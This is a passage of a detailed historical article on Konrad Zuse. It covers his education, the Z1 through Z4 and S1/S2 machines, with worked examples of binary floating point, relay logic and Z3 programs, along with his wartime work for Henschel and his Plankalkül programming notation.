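# Konrad Zuse: from Berlin civil engineer to builder of the Z3 and founder of Zuse KG

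## Engineering studies, Henschel and the mechanical Z1, 1927–1938

Konrad Zuse (1910–1995) was a German civil engineer who built some of the earliest program-controlled calculating machines, which carry out long calculations automatically from a prepared list of instructions. He began building them in Berlin in 1936 and demonstrated the best known, the Z3, in May 1941. After the war he founded Zuse KG, which made computers until the end of the 1960s. Germans commonly call him the father of the computer, but he is much less well known abroad.

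Zuse, the son of a postal official, grew up in Braunsberg (now Braniewo in Poland) and, from 1923, in Hoyerswerda. He spent much of his youth building machines with a Stabil set, a German construction toy similar to Meccano, and won several prizes for them, the last in 1928. He passed his school-leaving examination in 1927. The computer scientist Raúl Rojas writes in *Konrad Zuse's Early Computers* (2023) that Zuse enrolled soon afterwards at the Technische Hochschule in Berlin-Charlottenburg, today's Technical University; other accounts give 1928 or 1929.

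Zuse started in mechanical engineering but, according to Hackaday (2021), was put off by its rigid conformity. He switched to architecture, which bored him, then took a year off and tried graphic design for advertising. He returned to study civil engineering, and later wrote that it suited him because it let him combine his artistic interests with his skill in mechanical design. He graduated in 1935.

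### From a calculation form to a machine

Civil engineering also meant a great deal of arithmetic. Anyone who designs a bridge or a crane has to work out the stresses in it, and in the 1930s engineers did so by hand or with a desk calculator, on large forms with the formulas already printed on them. A very small form shows the principle. Two loads press on a beam, and the engineer wants their combined turning effect about one end, which is each load times its distance from that end, added up:

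| Load | Distance | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | Sum | 22 |

The engineer multiplies along the rows and adds down the last column. After entering the four numbers on the left, the engineer has nothing more to decide, and must repeat the whole calculation for the next beam. Zuse wrote a student paper in 1934 on how to arrange such calculations systematically. In *Bericht über meine Rechengeräte* (1945), he gave these structural calculations as his reason for designing a calculating machine and dated the idea to about twelve years earlier, around 1933. In his autobiography, he dated it to 1934 or 1935.

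His first design was nearly a mechanical copy of the paper form. Each box on the form became a cell, which stored a number in a row of upright pins, each set high or low. A movable head would travel across the cells, read the numbers it needed, calculate, and write the result into another cell. Zuse soon saw that the cells did not have to be arranged like the boxes on the form. If each cell had its own number, or address, the machine could fetch its contents from anywhere, and only the order of the operations still had to come from the form.

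That gave him the plan he kept for all his general machines up to 1945: a memory of numbered cells, a separate unit that calculates, and a program tape, a strip of punched film from which the machine reads its instructions in order. With the four entries of the beam form in cells 1 to 4, the same ten instructions on the tape would work for any two loads: load 1, load 2, multiply, store in 5, load 3, load 4, multiply, load 5, add, display.

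### Henschel, the memo and the money

In July 1935, straight after graduating, Zuse became a stress analyst at Henschel Flugzeugwerke, a Berlin company that had started building military aircraft two years earlier. He supervised structural calculations for aircraft wings, the kind of work that had bored him as a student. On 31 May 1936 he resigned to build his machine and start a business based on it.

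Zuse had already set out the design in *Die Rechenmaschine des Ingenieurs* (1936) ("The engineer's calculating machine"), a typescript he dated 30 January 1936. It gives five of its 42 sheets to "calculation plans", his term for programs, and eighteen to the number system. In April he turned to a patent attorney, Bruno Wolf. Priestley (2017), in *Konrad Zuse's 1936 patent*, describes an application on Wolf's letterhead dated 9 April. Priestley also told the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, about a handwritten note on the application that seems to record its filing two days later. Zuse wanted to protect the method as a whole, and his drafts, *Entwürfe zur Patentanmeldung Z 23 139 IX / 42m*, carry a title that translates as "Procedure for the automatic execution of calculations with the aid of calculating machines". A separate application dates from December 1936.

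Zuse's parents supplied the first money and let him use their living room, which was at Wrangelstrasse 37 in Kreuzberg according to the website of his eldest son, Horst Zuse (2016). Friends from the university gave small sums or came for weeks at a time to make metal parts. Rojas thinks none of them understood exactly how the machine worked, and one helper admitted, "I worked blind". In 1937 Zuse showed his work to Kurt Pannke, a designer of special calculators, who contributed 7,000 Reichsmark. This was a large sum for one man to give, since a house on the outskirts of Berlin cost about 30,000 at the time. But it was very little compared with the funding that Howard Aiken and John Mauchly, who built large computers in the United States a few years later, could get from universities, corporations and the military.

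### Binary and floating-point numbers

Desk calculators of the period worked in decimal, with wheels that turned to one of ten positions. Zuse knew almost nothing about how they worked inside and started from scratch. He chose binary numbers, in which every digit is 0 or 1 and every place is worth twice the place to its right. The number 12.5, which is 8 + 4 + ½, is 1100.1 in binary.

Binary numbers were attractive for mechanical reasons. Schweier and Saupe explain in *Funktions- und Konstruktionsprinzipien der programmgesteuerten mechanischen Rechenmaschine "Z1"* (1988) that decimal digits require parts with ten distinct states, while binary digits need only parts that are either on or off. The machine has to convert between binary and decimal because engineers want to enter and read decimal numbers, but in a long calculation the conversion takes a negligible share of the time.

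Numbers in engineering also vary enormously in size. Schweier and Saupe, who worked with Zuse as engineering students on a reconstruction of the Z1, give the example of 310,000 and 0.000321. A cell with a fixed point would need 40 binary places to hold either of them, and would still cut the smaller one short. Zuse therefore used floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a string of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that places the point. He called this notation "semi-logarithmic". For example, 12.5 is 1100.1 in binary. Moving the point three places to the left halves the number three times, and a factor of 2³ makes up for this, giving 1.1001 × 2³.

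In the memory of the Z1 a number took up 24 binary digits, or bits. For 12.5 they would be:

| Sign (1 bit) | Exponent (7 bits) | Mantissa after the point (16 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plus) | 0000011 (three) | 1001000000000000 |

Every mantissa in this form starts with a 1 before the point, so Zuse could leave that digit out of the memory and have the calculating unit put it back. The seven-bit exponent could be positive or negative, which let a cell hold magnitudes from about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

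This saving created a problem for zero, which has no leading 1. A designer can reserve a special exponent for zero, as Zuse did in the Z3. The Z1 had no such exponent and could not handle zero even as an intermediate result, as Rojas found in *The Z1* (2014). Zuse knew of the problem and left it for a later machine.

### Sliding plates as switches

Most of what historians know about the inside of the Z1 comes from Zuse's 1980s reconstruction, because an air raid destroyed the original in 1943 and only a few sketches and photographs survive. The basic component is well understood, however. It was a sheet-metal equivalent of a relay, an electrically operated switch used in telephone exchanges that is open or closed and so can represent 0 or 1. Zuse called his version a "mechanical relay".

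*The Design Principles of Konrad Zuse's Mechanical Computers* (Rojas, 2015) describes how the Z1's mechanical switch works. Each plate can slide by one step, with its resting position representing 0 and its displaced position representing 1. A driving plate moves back and forth in time with the machine. Next to it lies an output plate, and a small upright pin stands in openings cut through both. A control plate shifts the pin. When the control plate is at 1, the driving plate catches the pin, which drags the output plate along. When it is at 0, the driving plate slides past the pin and the output plate stays where it is.

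Logic comes from connecting such switches. The operation AND has to give 1 only if A and B are both 1. For this Zuse put two mechanical relays in a row, with a loose plate between them that is the output of the first and the driving plate of the second. One turn of a crank, by hand or by an electric motor, produced four strokes in four directions at right angles to each other. With A = 1 and B = 0 they go as follows:

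1. The control plate for A slides to 1. The control plate for B stays at 0.
2. The driving plate moves. The pin at A catches, so the loose plate moves too. The pin at B does not catch, and the output plate stays at 0. (Had B been 1, the motion would have gone all the way through and the output would be 1.)
3. The control plate for A slides back.
4. The driving plate and the loose plate slide back, and everything is ready for the next turn.

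Two side-by-side relays that can each push the same output plate make an OR. A relay whose pin catches at 0 and releases at 1 makes a NOT. An output plate can also serve as the control plate of another relay on the next stroke, so Zuse could chain these operations. He had developed his own way of calculating with such switches, and his former mathematics teacher pointed out that logicians already had it and called it propositional calculus.

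Addition shows what the chains could do. Here is 23 + 1, with the steps that Rojas reconstructed from the blueprints:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| First number (23) | 10111 |
| Second number (1) | 00001 |
| Places where exactly one of them has a 1 | 10110 |
| Places where both have a 1 | 00001 |
| Carries | 01110 |
| Result (24) | 11000 |

The third row is the sum without carries. The fourth row marks where a carry starts, and from there the carry moves left for as long as it meets 1s in the third row. To get the answer, the carries are compared with the third row, and a 1 is again written wherever exactly one of the two has a 1. In Zuse's adder, the linked plates pushed the carry through all its places in a single stroke, and the whole addition took one turn of the crank. In ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, carries travelled from one decimal place to the next. It is uncertain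 whether the 1938 machine had exactly this adder. Zuse described a somewhat different one in a paper he finished after the war, and his drawings for the reconstruction contain at least six versions.

### What the Z1 could do

Zuse first called the Z1 the V1, for *Versuchsmodell* (experimental model), and renamed it after the war to avoid association with the V2 rocket. In a note of March 1946 he dated the machine to 1936–1938. Rojas mostly uses the same dates, but in one place allows for completion in 1939. The machine had about 30,000 metal parts, according to Zuse Institute Berlin's *Architecture and Simulation of the Z1 Computer*.

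The memory held 16 numbers. The machine had eight instructions: add, subtract, multiply, divide, load from memory, store in memory, read a number in and display a result. The tape, which Zuse punched into discarded 35 mm film, could carry no numbers except addresses, so when a program needed data, the machine stopped. The operator then pulled out up to four decimal digits on a panel, set the decimal exponent with a lever and restarted the machine. Zuse aimed for about four turns of the crank per second, at which a multiplication, which needed 20 turns, would have taken about five seconds. The reconstruction has never run faster than one turn per second.

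In 1938 several visitors saw the Z1 calculate the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix. A determinant is a single number computed from a square table of numbers, and engineers encounter it when they solve systems of equations. For a 3 × 3 table, the calculation takes nine multiplications and five additions or subtractions, always in the same order. The problem suited the machine. The nine entries fit into 16 memory cells, and the operator only had to avoid tables that produced a difference of zero at an intermediate step. Zuse also had practical uses in mind. With his typescript *Die Rechenmaschine des Ingenieurs. Mathematische Probleme* (1938), he kept a calculation plan for the stresses in the cross-section of a girder.

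The Z1's instruction set had no conditional jump, an instruction that sends the machine to another part of the program depending on a result it has just computed. The Z1 read its tape from beginning to end, and at most an operator could glue the ends together to repeat the sequence. For practical purposes, this kept it from being a universal computer, one that can carry out any computation that can be written as a step-by-step procedure, given enough memory and time.

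Zuse later wrote that he had deliberately left out the conditional jump because it would have delayed delivery of his machines and because wartime conditions ruled out a memory large enough to hold the program. Rojas doubts this and suspects that Zuse overlooked the instruction's importance because he was thinking of forms that an engineer fills in from top to bottom. Rojas's explanation seems more likely for the Z1, which Zuse designed in peacetime with no customer waiting for it. The Z1's memory was indeed small, but a machine can also jump by winding its tape forward.

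The Z1 kept jamming. Zuse and his friends had cut the plates by hand, and thousands of them had to move in step. The weak point was the pins, which stood loose between two flat surfaces. If a plate pulled a pin off-centre, the pin tipped over, which shortened the stroke or wedged the pin against the cover above. Doubling the plates, so that they gripped each pin evenly from above and below, reduced the jamming but did not stop it. Zuse later called the mechanical Z1 a "dead end".

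The memory was more reliable than the calculating unit because its pins only had to rest in one of two positions until the machine read them. The design worked well enough for Zuse to reuse it in the Z4, which ran in Zurich until 1955. The calculating unit never became dependable, but it produced correct determinants when it ran, which Rojas takes as proof that the logical design was sound. Zuse had also drawn his circuits in a notation that showed only switches and their connections, so he could build the same circuits with telephone relays instead of sheet metal. Relays had no loose pins that could tip over.

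## The Z2, the Z3 and wartime work for Henschel, 1939–1944

In 1939 Zuse started on a small trial machine, later called the Z2, to find out whether telephone relays could replace his metal plates. He was interrupted when the army called him up on 26 August, a few days before the invasion of Poland. It sent him to the eastern front, where he spent about six months without taking part in direct combat.

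His friends tried to get him back. Helmut Schreyer, an electrical engineer he knew from a student society, offered the authorities an automatic air-defence system that would be ready in two years. According to Rojas, the officials replied that the war would be over by then. Kurt Pannke, who had helped to pay for the Z1, tried to arrange a transfer to Berlin. He and Zuse also discussed by letter whether the army might want a version of the machine for secret messages.

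That winter Zuse typed a proposal for a cipher machine made of his mechanical switches. It would treat each letter as five bits and combine them with five bits from a list of random ones, the key. In one of the two methods he suggested, the machine flips a bit of the letter wherever the key has a 1:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Letter | 01101 |
| Key | 11011 |
| Letter sent | 10110 |

A receiver with the same key flips the same bits back. To keep the key changing, the machine would use each coded letter to determine where in the list to read the next five key bits. But the list had only 32 places, so the key bits would soon have repeated, and Rojas thinks codebreakers could easily have broken the cipher. The military rejected the proposal.

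In the end, Henschel got Zuse out of the army. In March 1940 he joined the company's Special Section F, which developed radio-controlled flying bombs. The engineer Herbert Wagner soon took over the section. Zuse again supervised structural calculations, and he built his own machines in the evenings and at weekends.

### The Z2 and the first state money

Zuse finished the Z2 in 1940, again with money from Pannke. He reused the Z1's memory and tape reader and built only a new calculating unit, using about 200 relays. One relay can switch the current that operates the next, so Zuse could chain them as he had chained his plates.

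The Z2 used 16-bit fixed-point numbers and displayed its results in binary. Zuse left no full description of what it could do. Rojas infers from the small number of relays that it could add, subtract and multiply but not divide. Those operations were enough to calculate the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix, which friends of Zuse remembered seeing it do in 1940.

Professor Teichmann of the DVL, the German aviation research institute, was among those who saw the Z2. He worked on wing flutter, a vibration that can make an aircraft uncontrollable, and his theoretical work required long calculations with determinants. The DVL agreed to help pay for the next machine, the Z3, which Zuse had already begun. It is unclear how much it paid. Zuse's son Horst Zuse (2016), in *Konrad Zuse's Computer Z3*, describes "a small support by the government", while Rojas calls the funding partial in one chapter and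 says in another that it covered most of the construction. It was the first public money for a project previously funded by family, friends and Pannke.

### Schreyer's vacuum tubes

When Schreyer first saw the Z1, in 1937, he suggested building the machine with vacuum tubes. A tube can switch a current on and off as a relay does, but it has no moving parts and works thousands of times faster. Schreyer made tube circuits the subject of his doctorate, and in 1938 he and Zuse showed some of them to a small group at the Technische Hochschule. When asked how many tubes a whole calculating machine would need, they said 2,000, with several thousand other components, and the audience groaned. The most complex tube circuits of the time had a few hundred tubes, and the electricity alone seemed prohibitive.

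Zuse himself wanted a machine that medium-sized companies could afford and that would one day fit on a desk, and he did not believe that tubes would become as cheap and reliable as relays or even mechanical parts. In 1952 he recalled that he and Schreyer had thought the electronic machine was a wonderful idea that had to wait for robust components.

In a 1939 letter to the army, Schreyer promised a computer that would perform up to 10,000 operations a second. He and Zuse proposed it to the armed forces' high command in 1940, which turned it down after hearing that the work would take two or three years. Schreyer completed his dissertation in October 1941, and it was promptly classified as secret. He built test circuits but never a complete computer.

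Schreyer was right that tubes would be faster, as ENIAC later multiplied about 15,000 times faster than the Z3 did with relays. But ENIAC was built for the American military by a team of first-rate electronic engineers, and it solved its first problem only in December 1945. Relays were the sensible choice with the means Zuse had, and he used them to build a working machine four years earlier.

### The Z3

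Zuse built the Z3 in a workshop at Methfesselstrasse 7 in Kreuzberg, across the street from his parents' new flat. In April 1941 he founded a company there, Zuse Ingenieurbüro und Apparatebau, or Zuse Apparatebau for short. Rojas calls it the first company in the world whose only purpose was to develop computers.

On 12 May 1941 Zuse demonstrated the finished Z3 to five scientists, with no press present. By Horst Zuse's count it had about 2,600 relays, 600 for calculation and control and 2,000 for the memory. Rojas's figures add up to about 2,400. The memory held 64 numbers of 22 bits each, with one bit for the sign, seven for the exponent and fourteen for the mantissa. Each relay stored one bit, so the numbers took up 1,408 relays. Most of the other relays in the memory were used to find the right cell.

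An electric motor turned a drum that sent current to the groups of relays in a fixed order, about five times a second. The drum also cut the current when the relays switched, which stopped their contacts from sparking and wearing out. The operator entered decimal numbers of up to four digits on a keyboard and read the results from rows of lamps.

Unlike the Z1, the Z3 could also handle zero. It treated any number with the exponent −64 as zero and any number with the exponent 63 as infinity. If a calculation had no defined result, such as zero divided by zero, a warning lamp came on and the machine stopped.

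The Z3 never went into everyday service, and Konrad Zuse later listed it as experimental, although Horst Zuse writes that his father achieved a breakthrough in the flutter calculations with his equipment. The machine served mainly as evidence that helped Zuse get a loan and then a contract for a larger machine, the Z4.

The army called Zuse up a second time. Rojas dates this to the summer of 1941 in one chapter and to 1942 in another, but in both versions Zuse was back within about a week. The DVL wanted his computers but did not have enough priority to free him from military service, whereas Wagner's flying bombs did. Wagner let him spend part of his working time on his own projects, and for most of the war he worked for Henschel only about a day and a half a week.

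### A program on the tape

The Z3 had the Z1's eight instructions plus one for square roots. Each instruction took up one row of the tape, which had room for eight holes. The calculating unit had two registers, R1 and R2, which held the two numbers it was working on. The first number a program loaded went into R1 and the next into R2. Every result went into R1 and left R2 empty.

Suppose the machine has to calculate *a* × *x* + *b*, with *a* = 3 in cell 1, *x* = 4 in cell 2 and *b* = 5 in cell 3. In the codes that Rojas gives, where Pr means load, Lm multiply, Ls₁ add and Ld display, the program is:

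| Instruction | Holes (1 = hole) | R1 afterwards | R2 afterwards | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pr 1 | 11 000001 | 3 | empty | 1 |
| Pr 2 | 11 000010 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lm | 01 001000 | 12 | empty | 16 |
| Pr 3 | 11 000011 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Ls₁ | 01 100000 | 17 | empty | 3 |
| Ld | 01 111000 | empty | empty | 9 to 41 |

The lamps show 17, and the machine stops so that the operator can write the number down. The program takes 22 cycles, or about four seconds, to reach that last instruction. To use it for many values of *x*, the programmer would add two instructions at the start: Lu, which stops the machine until the operator keys in a number, and Ps 2, which stores that number in cell 2.

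### How the Z3 multiplied

A multiplication took about three seconds because the machine carried it out as a series of additions, much as people do on paper. The series was controlled by a stepping switch, a rotating arm that moves on by one contact in every cycle. Each contact was wired to the relays that had to act in that cycle, so turning the arm carried out the steps in the right order.

The main step was always the same. The machine halved its running total, and then added the second number if the next digit of the first number, read from the right, was a 1. For 1.25 × 1.5 the first number is 1.01 in binary:

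| Cycle | Total after halving | Digit | Added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | nothing | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

The Z3 could halve a binary number by shifting it one place to the right on its way into the adder. Multiplication took fifteen such steps, one for each digit of the mantissa, counting the leading 1 that the memory left out. Meanwhile, a separate part of the calculating unit added the exponents. Rojas counts 16 cycles for the whole multiplication in his detailed chapter on the Z3, but 18 in his overview.

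Division and square roots had their own stepping switches and used the same adder. Zuse could therefore improve an operation by rewiring its switch, without changing the rest of the machine. This design saved a great many relays, and Rojas sees it as one reason Zuse's machine could rival much better funded ones.

### Whether the Z3 was a universal computer

Like the Z1, the Z3 had no conditional jump, though its operator could loop the program tape. In 1998 Rojas showed that a program on a looped tape can use ordinary arithmetic in place of a conditional jump.

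Take a program with two sections. Section 0 adds 1 to a number *y*, section 1 subtracts 1 from it, and only one of them should take effect. The tape runs through both every time. Each section has a switch value *t*, which is 0 if the section is the chosen one and 1 if it is not, and each section calculates

new *y* = old *y* × *t* + result × (1 − *t*)

If *y* is 7 and section 1 is the chosen one, this happens:

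| Section | *t* | Calculation | *y* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (add 1) | 1 | 7 × 1 + 8 × 0 | 7 |
| 1 (subtract 1) | 0 | 7 × 0 + 6 × 1 | 6 |

The program also calculates the switch values by arithmetic. One memory cell holds *z*, the number of the chosen section. Section 0 calculates *t* = 1 − (1 − *z*)², and section 1 uses *t* = 1 − (0 − *z*)². When *z* = 1, the results are 1 and 0, as in the table. A program with more sections needs more binary digits for *z*, and each section multiplies together one such bracket per digit before squaring. To jump, a section writes a new number into *z* before the tape comes round again.

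The loop also has to end, and for this Rojas uses the Z3's warning lamp. On every pass, the program divides zero by a number that it sets to zero when the work is done. The undefined result then stops the machine.

With these tricks, a looped tape could carry out any computation that a modern computer with limited memory can. The Z3 had no conditional branch instruction, but its multiplication included a conditional step, adding or not adding at each digit depending on the digit's value. Rojas's formulas let a programmer use that step.

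This method is extremely slow. An addition that normally takes about a second, including loading the numbers, takes about eight because it needs two extra multiplications. The machine has to do this for every section on every pass, though it keeps only one result. A larger memory also needs a longer tape, which Rojas admits is a weakness, since a universal computer should be able to take on more memory without other changes. He answers that real computers also have to be extended once they have more memory than their addresses can reach. He does not suggest that anyone would have programmed the Z3 this way.

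Elsewhere in the same book, Rojas writes that the Z1 and Z3 "were not fully fledged computers". He requires a small set of instructions that includes a conditional jump, and finds that no other early machine up to 1945 met this standard either. He considers the Manchester Mark 1, which ran its first program in 1948, the first universal computer. This judgment is compatible with the 1998 proof, which concerns what the Z3's arithmetic could be made to do, because here he is judging the instructions its users had. The judgment matters more for the history of the Z3, since nobody wrote a program of the kind used in the proof while the machine existed, and Zuse had not designed it with such programs in mind.

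### Wing corrections: the S1 and S2

Zuse's next two machines had much narrower purposes. Wagner's section was developing the HS-293, a flying bomb that weighed almost a ton and looked like a small aircraft. A bomber released it, a rocket propelled it, and a man in the bomber steered it by radio with a small joystick.

The first HS-293s had expensive precision-made wings. To save money, Henschel changed to simpler wings with an aluminium skin, but these never had quite the right shape. The errors could make a bomb shake or pull to one side until nobody could steer it. Wagner had each wing measured at dozens of points and then set at a slightly different angle to compensate. Staff with desk calculators worked out the angles in two shifts. One bomb could take dozens of hours, which held up production.

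Around the end of 1941 Zuse proposed a machine for this calculation, the S1 (S for *Sondermaschine*, special machine), which went into use in 1942. He based it on the circuits of the Z3 but left out the tape. The S1 had about 600 relays, plus stepping switches, and could perform only one calculation. An operator could not even use it to add two numbers of their choice.

The operator entered 96 measurements by hand, in 24 groups of four taken from matching points on the left and right, above and below. Lamps showed which number to enter next. The S1 added and subtracted the four numbers in each group, so that errors that were the same on both sides could cancel out, and multiplied the result by a fixed weight for that part of the wing. It used the totals to calculate one correction each for the left wing, the right wing and the tail.

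By then the slowest part was taking the measurements and typing them in, so Zuse designed the S2 to read the gauges itself. Electrical pulses moved a lever towards each gauge in tiny equal steps until it touched a contact, and the number of pulses gave the measurement. The S2 was to take 176 measurements, read each gauge again as the lever went back, and sound an alarm if the two calculations disagreed. Rojas thinks the S1 and S2 were probably the first digital computers built to control a factory process.

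The S2 never entered production. In 1944 Zuse was installing it at a Henschel factory in what is now the Czech Republic when the order came to dismantle the plant. He went on assembling it while workers took away the equipment around him. The machine worked, but it was then packed up too and disappeared. Sources disagree about what happened to the S1. Rojas writes in one chapter that it was in constant use until a bombing raid destroyed it in 1944, but a table elsewhere in his book lists it as dismantled. According to Horst Zuse, it worked only until 1943.

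### Zuse's part in the war effort

Zuse never joined the Nazi Party, and he sought no political office or academic post. Some people close to him did join the party, including Schreyer, who became a member in May 1933. In a modern novel about Zuse, the fictional Zuse says that none of his friends were party members, which appears to be wrong.

Very little is known about what Zuse thought of the Nazi regime. He wrote only a few paragraphs about it in his autobiography. There he said that three Jewish members had left his student society "voluntarily", and he hardly commented on the expulsion of Jewish students and professors. Rojas complains that neither Zuse nor Schreyer ever gave a proper account of what they knew in those years.

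The S1 made a weapon cheaper and faster to produce. In the 1984 edition of his autobiography, Zuse compared the modern engineer's position to Faust's bargain with the devil. He suggested that the best scientists and engineers usually have to work for more or less questionable business and military interests or give up their line of work.

This describes part of his own case. In 1940 he had to choose between Henschel and the front, and only an arms company had the influence to bring him home. But nobody seems to have forced the S1 on him. He proposed it to Wagner, just as he had offered the army a cipher machine, and both proposals also served his wish to keep building computers. Rojas judges him similarly, calling him "certainly no resistance hero" and a man obsessed with his work, who adapted to any circumstances that let him continue. Rojas writes that wartime conditions compelled Zuse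 to give his research a military side, but "he did it willingly".

### The air raids

On 21 December 1943 bombs destroyed the workshop at Methfesselstrasse 7 and the Z3 with it. Zuse's photographs and papers on the machine burned too, and no picture of the original survives. Rojas dates the loss of the Z1 to 1943 as well. Other accounts say a raid on 30 January 1944 hit Zuse's parents' flat and destroyed both the Z1 and the Z2.

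## The Z4 and the Plankalkül: Berlin, Hinterstein, Hopferau and Zurich, 1942–1955

Zuse started the Z4 in 1942 with a loan from the DVL, and the machine survived the air raids. He wanted a machine that engineers could use every day, which the Z3 had never been. Rojas writes that the Aviation Ministry later took over the contract and intended the Z4 for Henschel. Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, cite two estimates of what the DVL paid Zuse over the years, 50,000 Reichsmark from the historian Hartmut Petzold and more than 250,000 from the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

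Zuse expected to finish the Z4 within a year and a half. In *Computer Design – Past, Present, Future* (1987), a talk he gave in Sweden, he said he had planned a memory for 1,024 numbers and several tape readers. But staff and materials ran short, and the bombing forced him to move the machine several times. By February 1945 his company had 20 employees and the machine almost worked, but it had only one tape reader and a memory for 12 numbers.

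### What the Z4 added to the Z3

The Z4 had the same basic design as the Z3, but its numbers were longer:

| Bits for | Z3 | Z4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 |
| Exponent | 7 | 7 |
| Mantissa after the point | 14 | 23 |
| Special values | – | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 32 |

The longer mantissa raised the accuracy from between four and five decimal digits to about seven. The extra bit marked special values such as infinity. The Z3 had stopped at an undefined result, but the Z4 could store it as a separate value, which Zuse wrote as "?".

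Zuse went back to sliding metal plates for the memory. In 1943 he estimated that a memory for 1,000 numbers would need 45,000 relays, whereas a mechanical one would cover only one or two square metres. He thought that parts made as finely as those of a pocket watch could shrink a whole computer to the size of a typewriter, for use in cars, ships and aircraft. Fetching a number from the plates took half a second, but the calculating unit could keep working in the meantime.

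The Z4 also had many more instructions. It could square a number, pick the larger of two, or multiply by a built-in constant such as π. Preparing a tape was much easier because the Z4 had a key for each operation that punched the right holes, whereas Z3 programmers had to translate every instruction into binary code themselves. Zuse had also hoped to let engineers type in a whole formula, brackets included, and have the machine turn it into instructions as a compiler does today, but he ran out of time.

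### From Berlin to the Allgäu

As the Soviet army approached Berlin, one of Zuse's colleagues arranged transport for the Z4 by presenting it as strategically important. The machine was still called the V4, which helped because the name sounded like a successor to the V1 and V2 weapons. Accounts place its departure in February or March 1945. Rojas writes that it left by train, while Copeland and Sommaruga write that it left on an army truck.

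The Z4 went first to an aerodynamics laboratory in Göttingen. Zuse wrote soon afterwards that he completed it there a few days before Allied troops took the city. In his 1987 talk he said he demonstrated it to Ludwig Prandtl and other Göttingen professors on 28 April, but this date must be wrong, since American troops had arrived on 8 April.

The Aviation Ministry then ordered him to take the Z4 to the underground factories in the Harz mountains that produced the V1 and V2. Zuse visited them and later described "horrible conditions" and 20,000 concentration camp prisoners working there as slaves. He refused to leave the machine in the tunnels, and recalled saying, "Anywhere at all, only not here."

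Zuse got away with help from Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V2, or from people around him. Copeland and Sommaruga, who draw on interviews Zuse gave in 1968 and 1975, write that Zuse and about a dozen of his staff were able to join a special convoy taking von Braun to Bavaria. In 1987 Zuse mentioned only that von Braun's staff had helped him find a truck. Horst Zuse, in *Zuse-Companies and Computers from 1936 to 1949*, writes that his father met von Braun just once, at a house in the Allgäu, and then left von Braun's group. These accounts are compatible, since Zuse could have travelled with the convoy without meeting von Braun on the way.

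Zuse settled in Hinterstein, a village at the end of an Alpine valley, and hid the Z4 under hay in a hotel's shed. According to Horst Zuse, French and American troops looked for the machine but did not find it. Zuse made woodcuts of the village and a nearby waterfall and sold them to farmers and American soldiers to get food. He repaired parts of the memory with metal from the Allies' tin cans. He could do little other work on the machine, so he turned to a theory of programming that he had been sketching during the war.

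### The Plankalkül

The Plankalkül, or "calculus of programs", is a notation for writing programs without using the instructions of a particular machine. Rojas calls it the first high-level programming language ever proposed. Zuse had intended it for a doctoral thesis, which he never submitted. In 1945 he wrote it up by hand on about 250 sheets.

Besides a notation, Zuse originally hoped to find rules that would turn a logical description of a problem into a program for solving it, just as the rules of algebra turn the equation *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 into a formula for *x*. He found no general method, so in his examples he wrote the description at the top as a comment and worked out the program himself.

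All data in the Plankalkül consist of bits. The code 8.0 means a group of eight bits, which can hold a number, and 3.8.0 means a list of three such groups. The letter V stands for the data a program receives, Z for intermediate values and R for results. Here is a program that finds the largest of three numbers, in a simplified notation that Rojas and his colleagues devised:

| Program | Meaning |
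|---|---|
| `P1 largest (V0[:3.8.0]) => R0[:8.0]` | Program 1, "largest", takes a list of three numbers, V0, and returns one number, R0. |
| `V0[0:8.0] => Z1[:8.0]` | Copy the first number in the list, which has the position 0, into Z1. |
| `W1(3) [` | Do the following three times, with *i* = 0, 1 and 2. |
| `Z1[:8.0] < V0[i:8.0] -> V0[i:8.0] => Z1[:8.0]` | If Z1 is smaller than the number at position *i*, copy that number into Z1. |
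| `]` | End of the loop. |
| `Z1[:8.0] => R0[:8.0]` | Return Z1 as the result. |
| `END` | End of the program. |

With the list 4, 9, 6, the variable Z1 starts as 4. It stays at 4 on the first pass, changes to 9 on the second and stays at 9 on the third, because 9 is not smaller than 6.

Zuse himself spread each variable over several lines. In his layout the line with the condition looks roughly like this:

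```
  | Z   < V   → V   ⇒ Z
V | 1     0     0     1
K |       i     i
S | 8.0   8.0   8.0   8.0
```

Line V gives the number of each variable, K the position in a list and S the type of data.

Zuse's longest example was chess. He had learned the game in 1937 because he thought a machine might play it, and a year later he told friends a computer would beat the world champion in 50 years. IBM's Deep Blue did so in a match in 1997. Zuse described the board as 64 groups of four bits, one group for each square, and wrote about 120 routines to test whether a move is legal, recognise check and castling, and produce the position after a move.

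The routines could not play a game, however, because Zuse never wrote the one that would generate all possible moves. It appears only as a note in the last line of the manuscript. His notebooks from 1941–42 contain tree diagrams of moves and replies, so he knew what such a program would have to do. He judged positions crudely, counting a pawn as 1, a bishop or knight as 2, a rook as 3 and a queen as 4, which makes two knights worth as much as a queen. Alan Turing, who worked out a chess program on paper a few years later, gave a knight 3 and a queen 10 and also considered where the pieces stood.

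No computer of the time could have run the Plankalkül. Zuse had in mind a "logistic machine", with a memory of single bits and a processor that performed only AND, OR and NOT. Rojas says Zuse built only a small prototype. According to *Konrad Zuse*, a biographical page at the University of Jena, an experimental model called the L3 reached Hinterstein with the Z4.

Zuse published a few short papers on the Plankalkül, but hardly anyone took it up. In 1987 he said it had gone too deeply into difficult problems that others preferred to leave for later. The languages of the 1950s were designed for actual computers and mostly for numerical work. By then Zuse was too busy with his company to join the debate about them. Rojas adds that the notation was too ambitious and in places ambiguous, and that its lack of automatic checks on data types would have made errors very hard to find. The awkward layout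 may also have discouraged people from writing a compiler.

The full text did not appear until 1972. Rojas says his team in Berlin was the first to implement the language, in 1999, but elsewhere in his book he dates the first running programs to February 2000. Other accounts credit Joachim Hohmann, who wrote a dissertation on the Plankalkül in 1975. Rojas's team implemented only part of the language and left out the operations on sets and logical formulas.

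### Hopferau, IBM and Remington Rand

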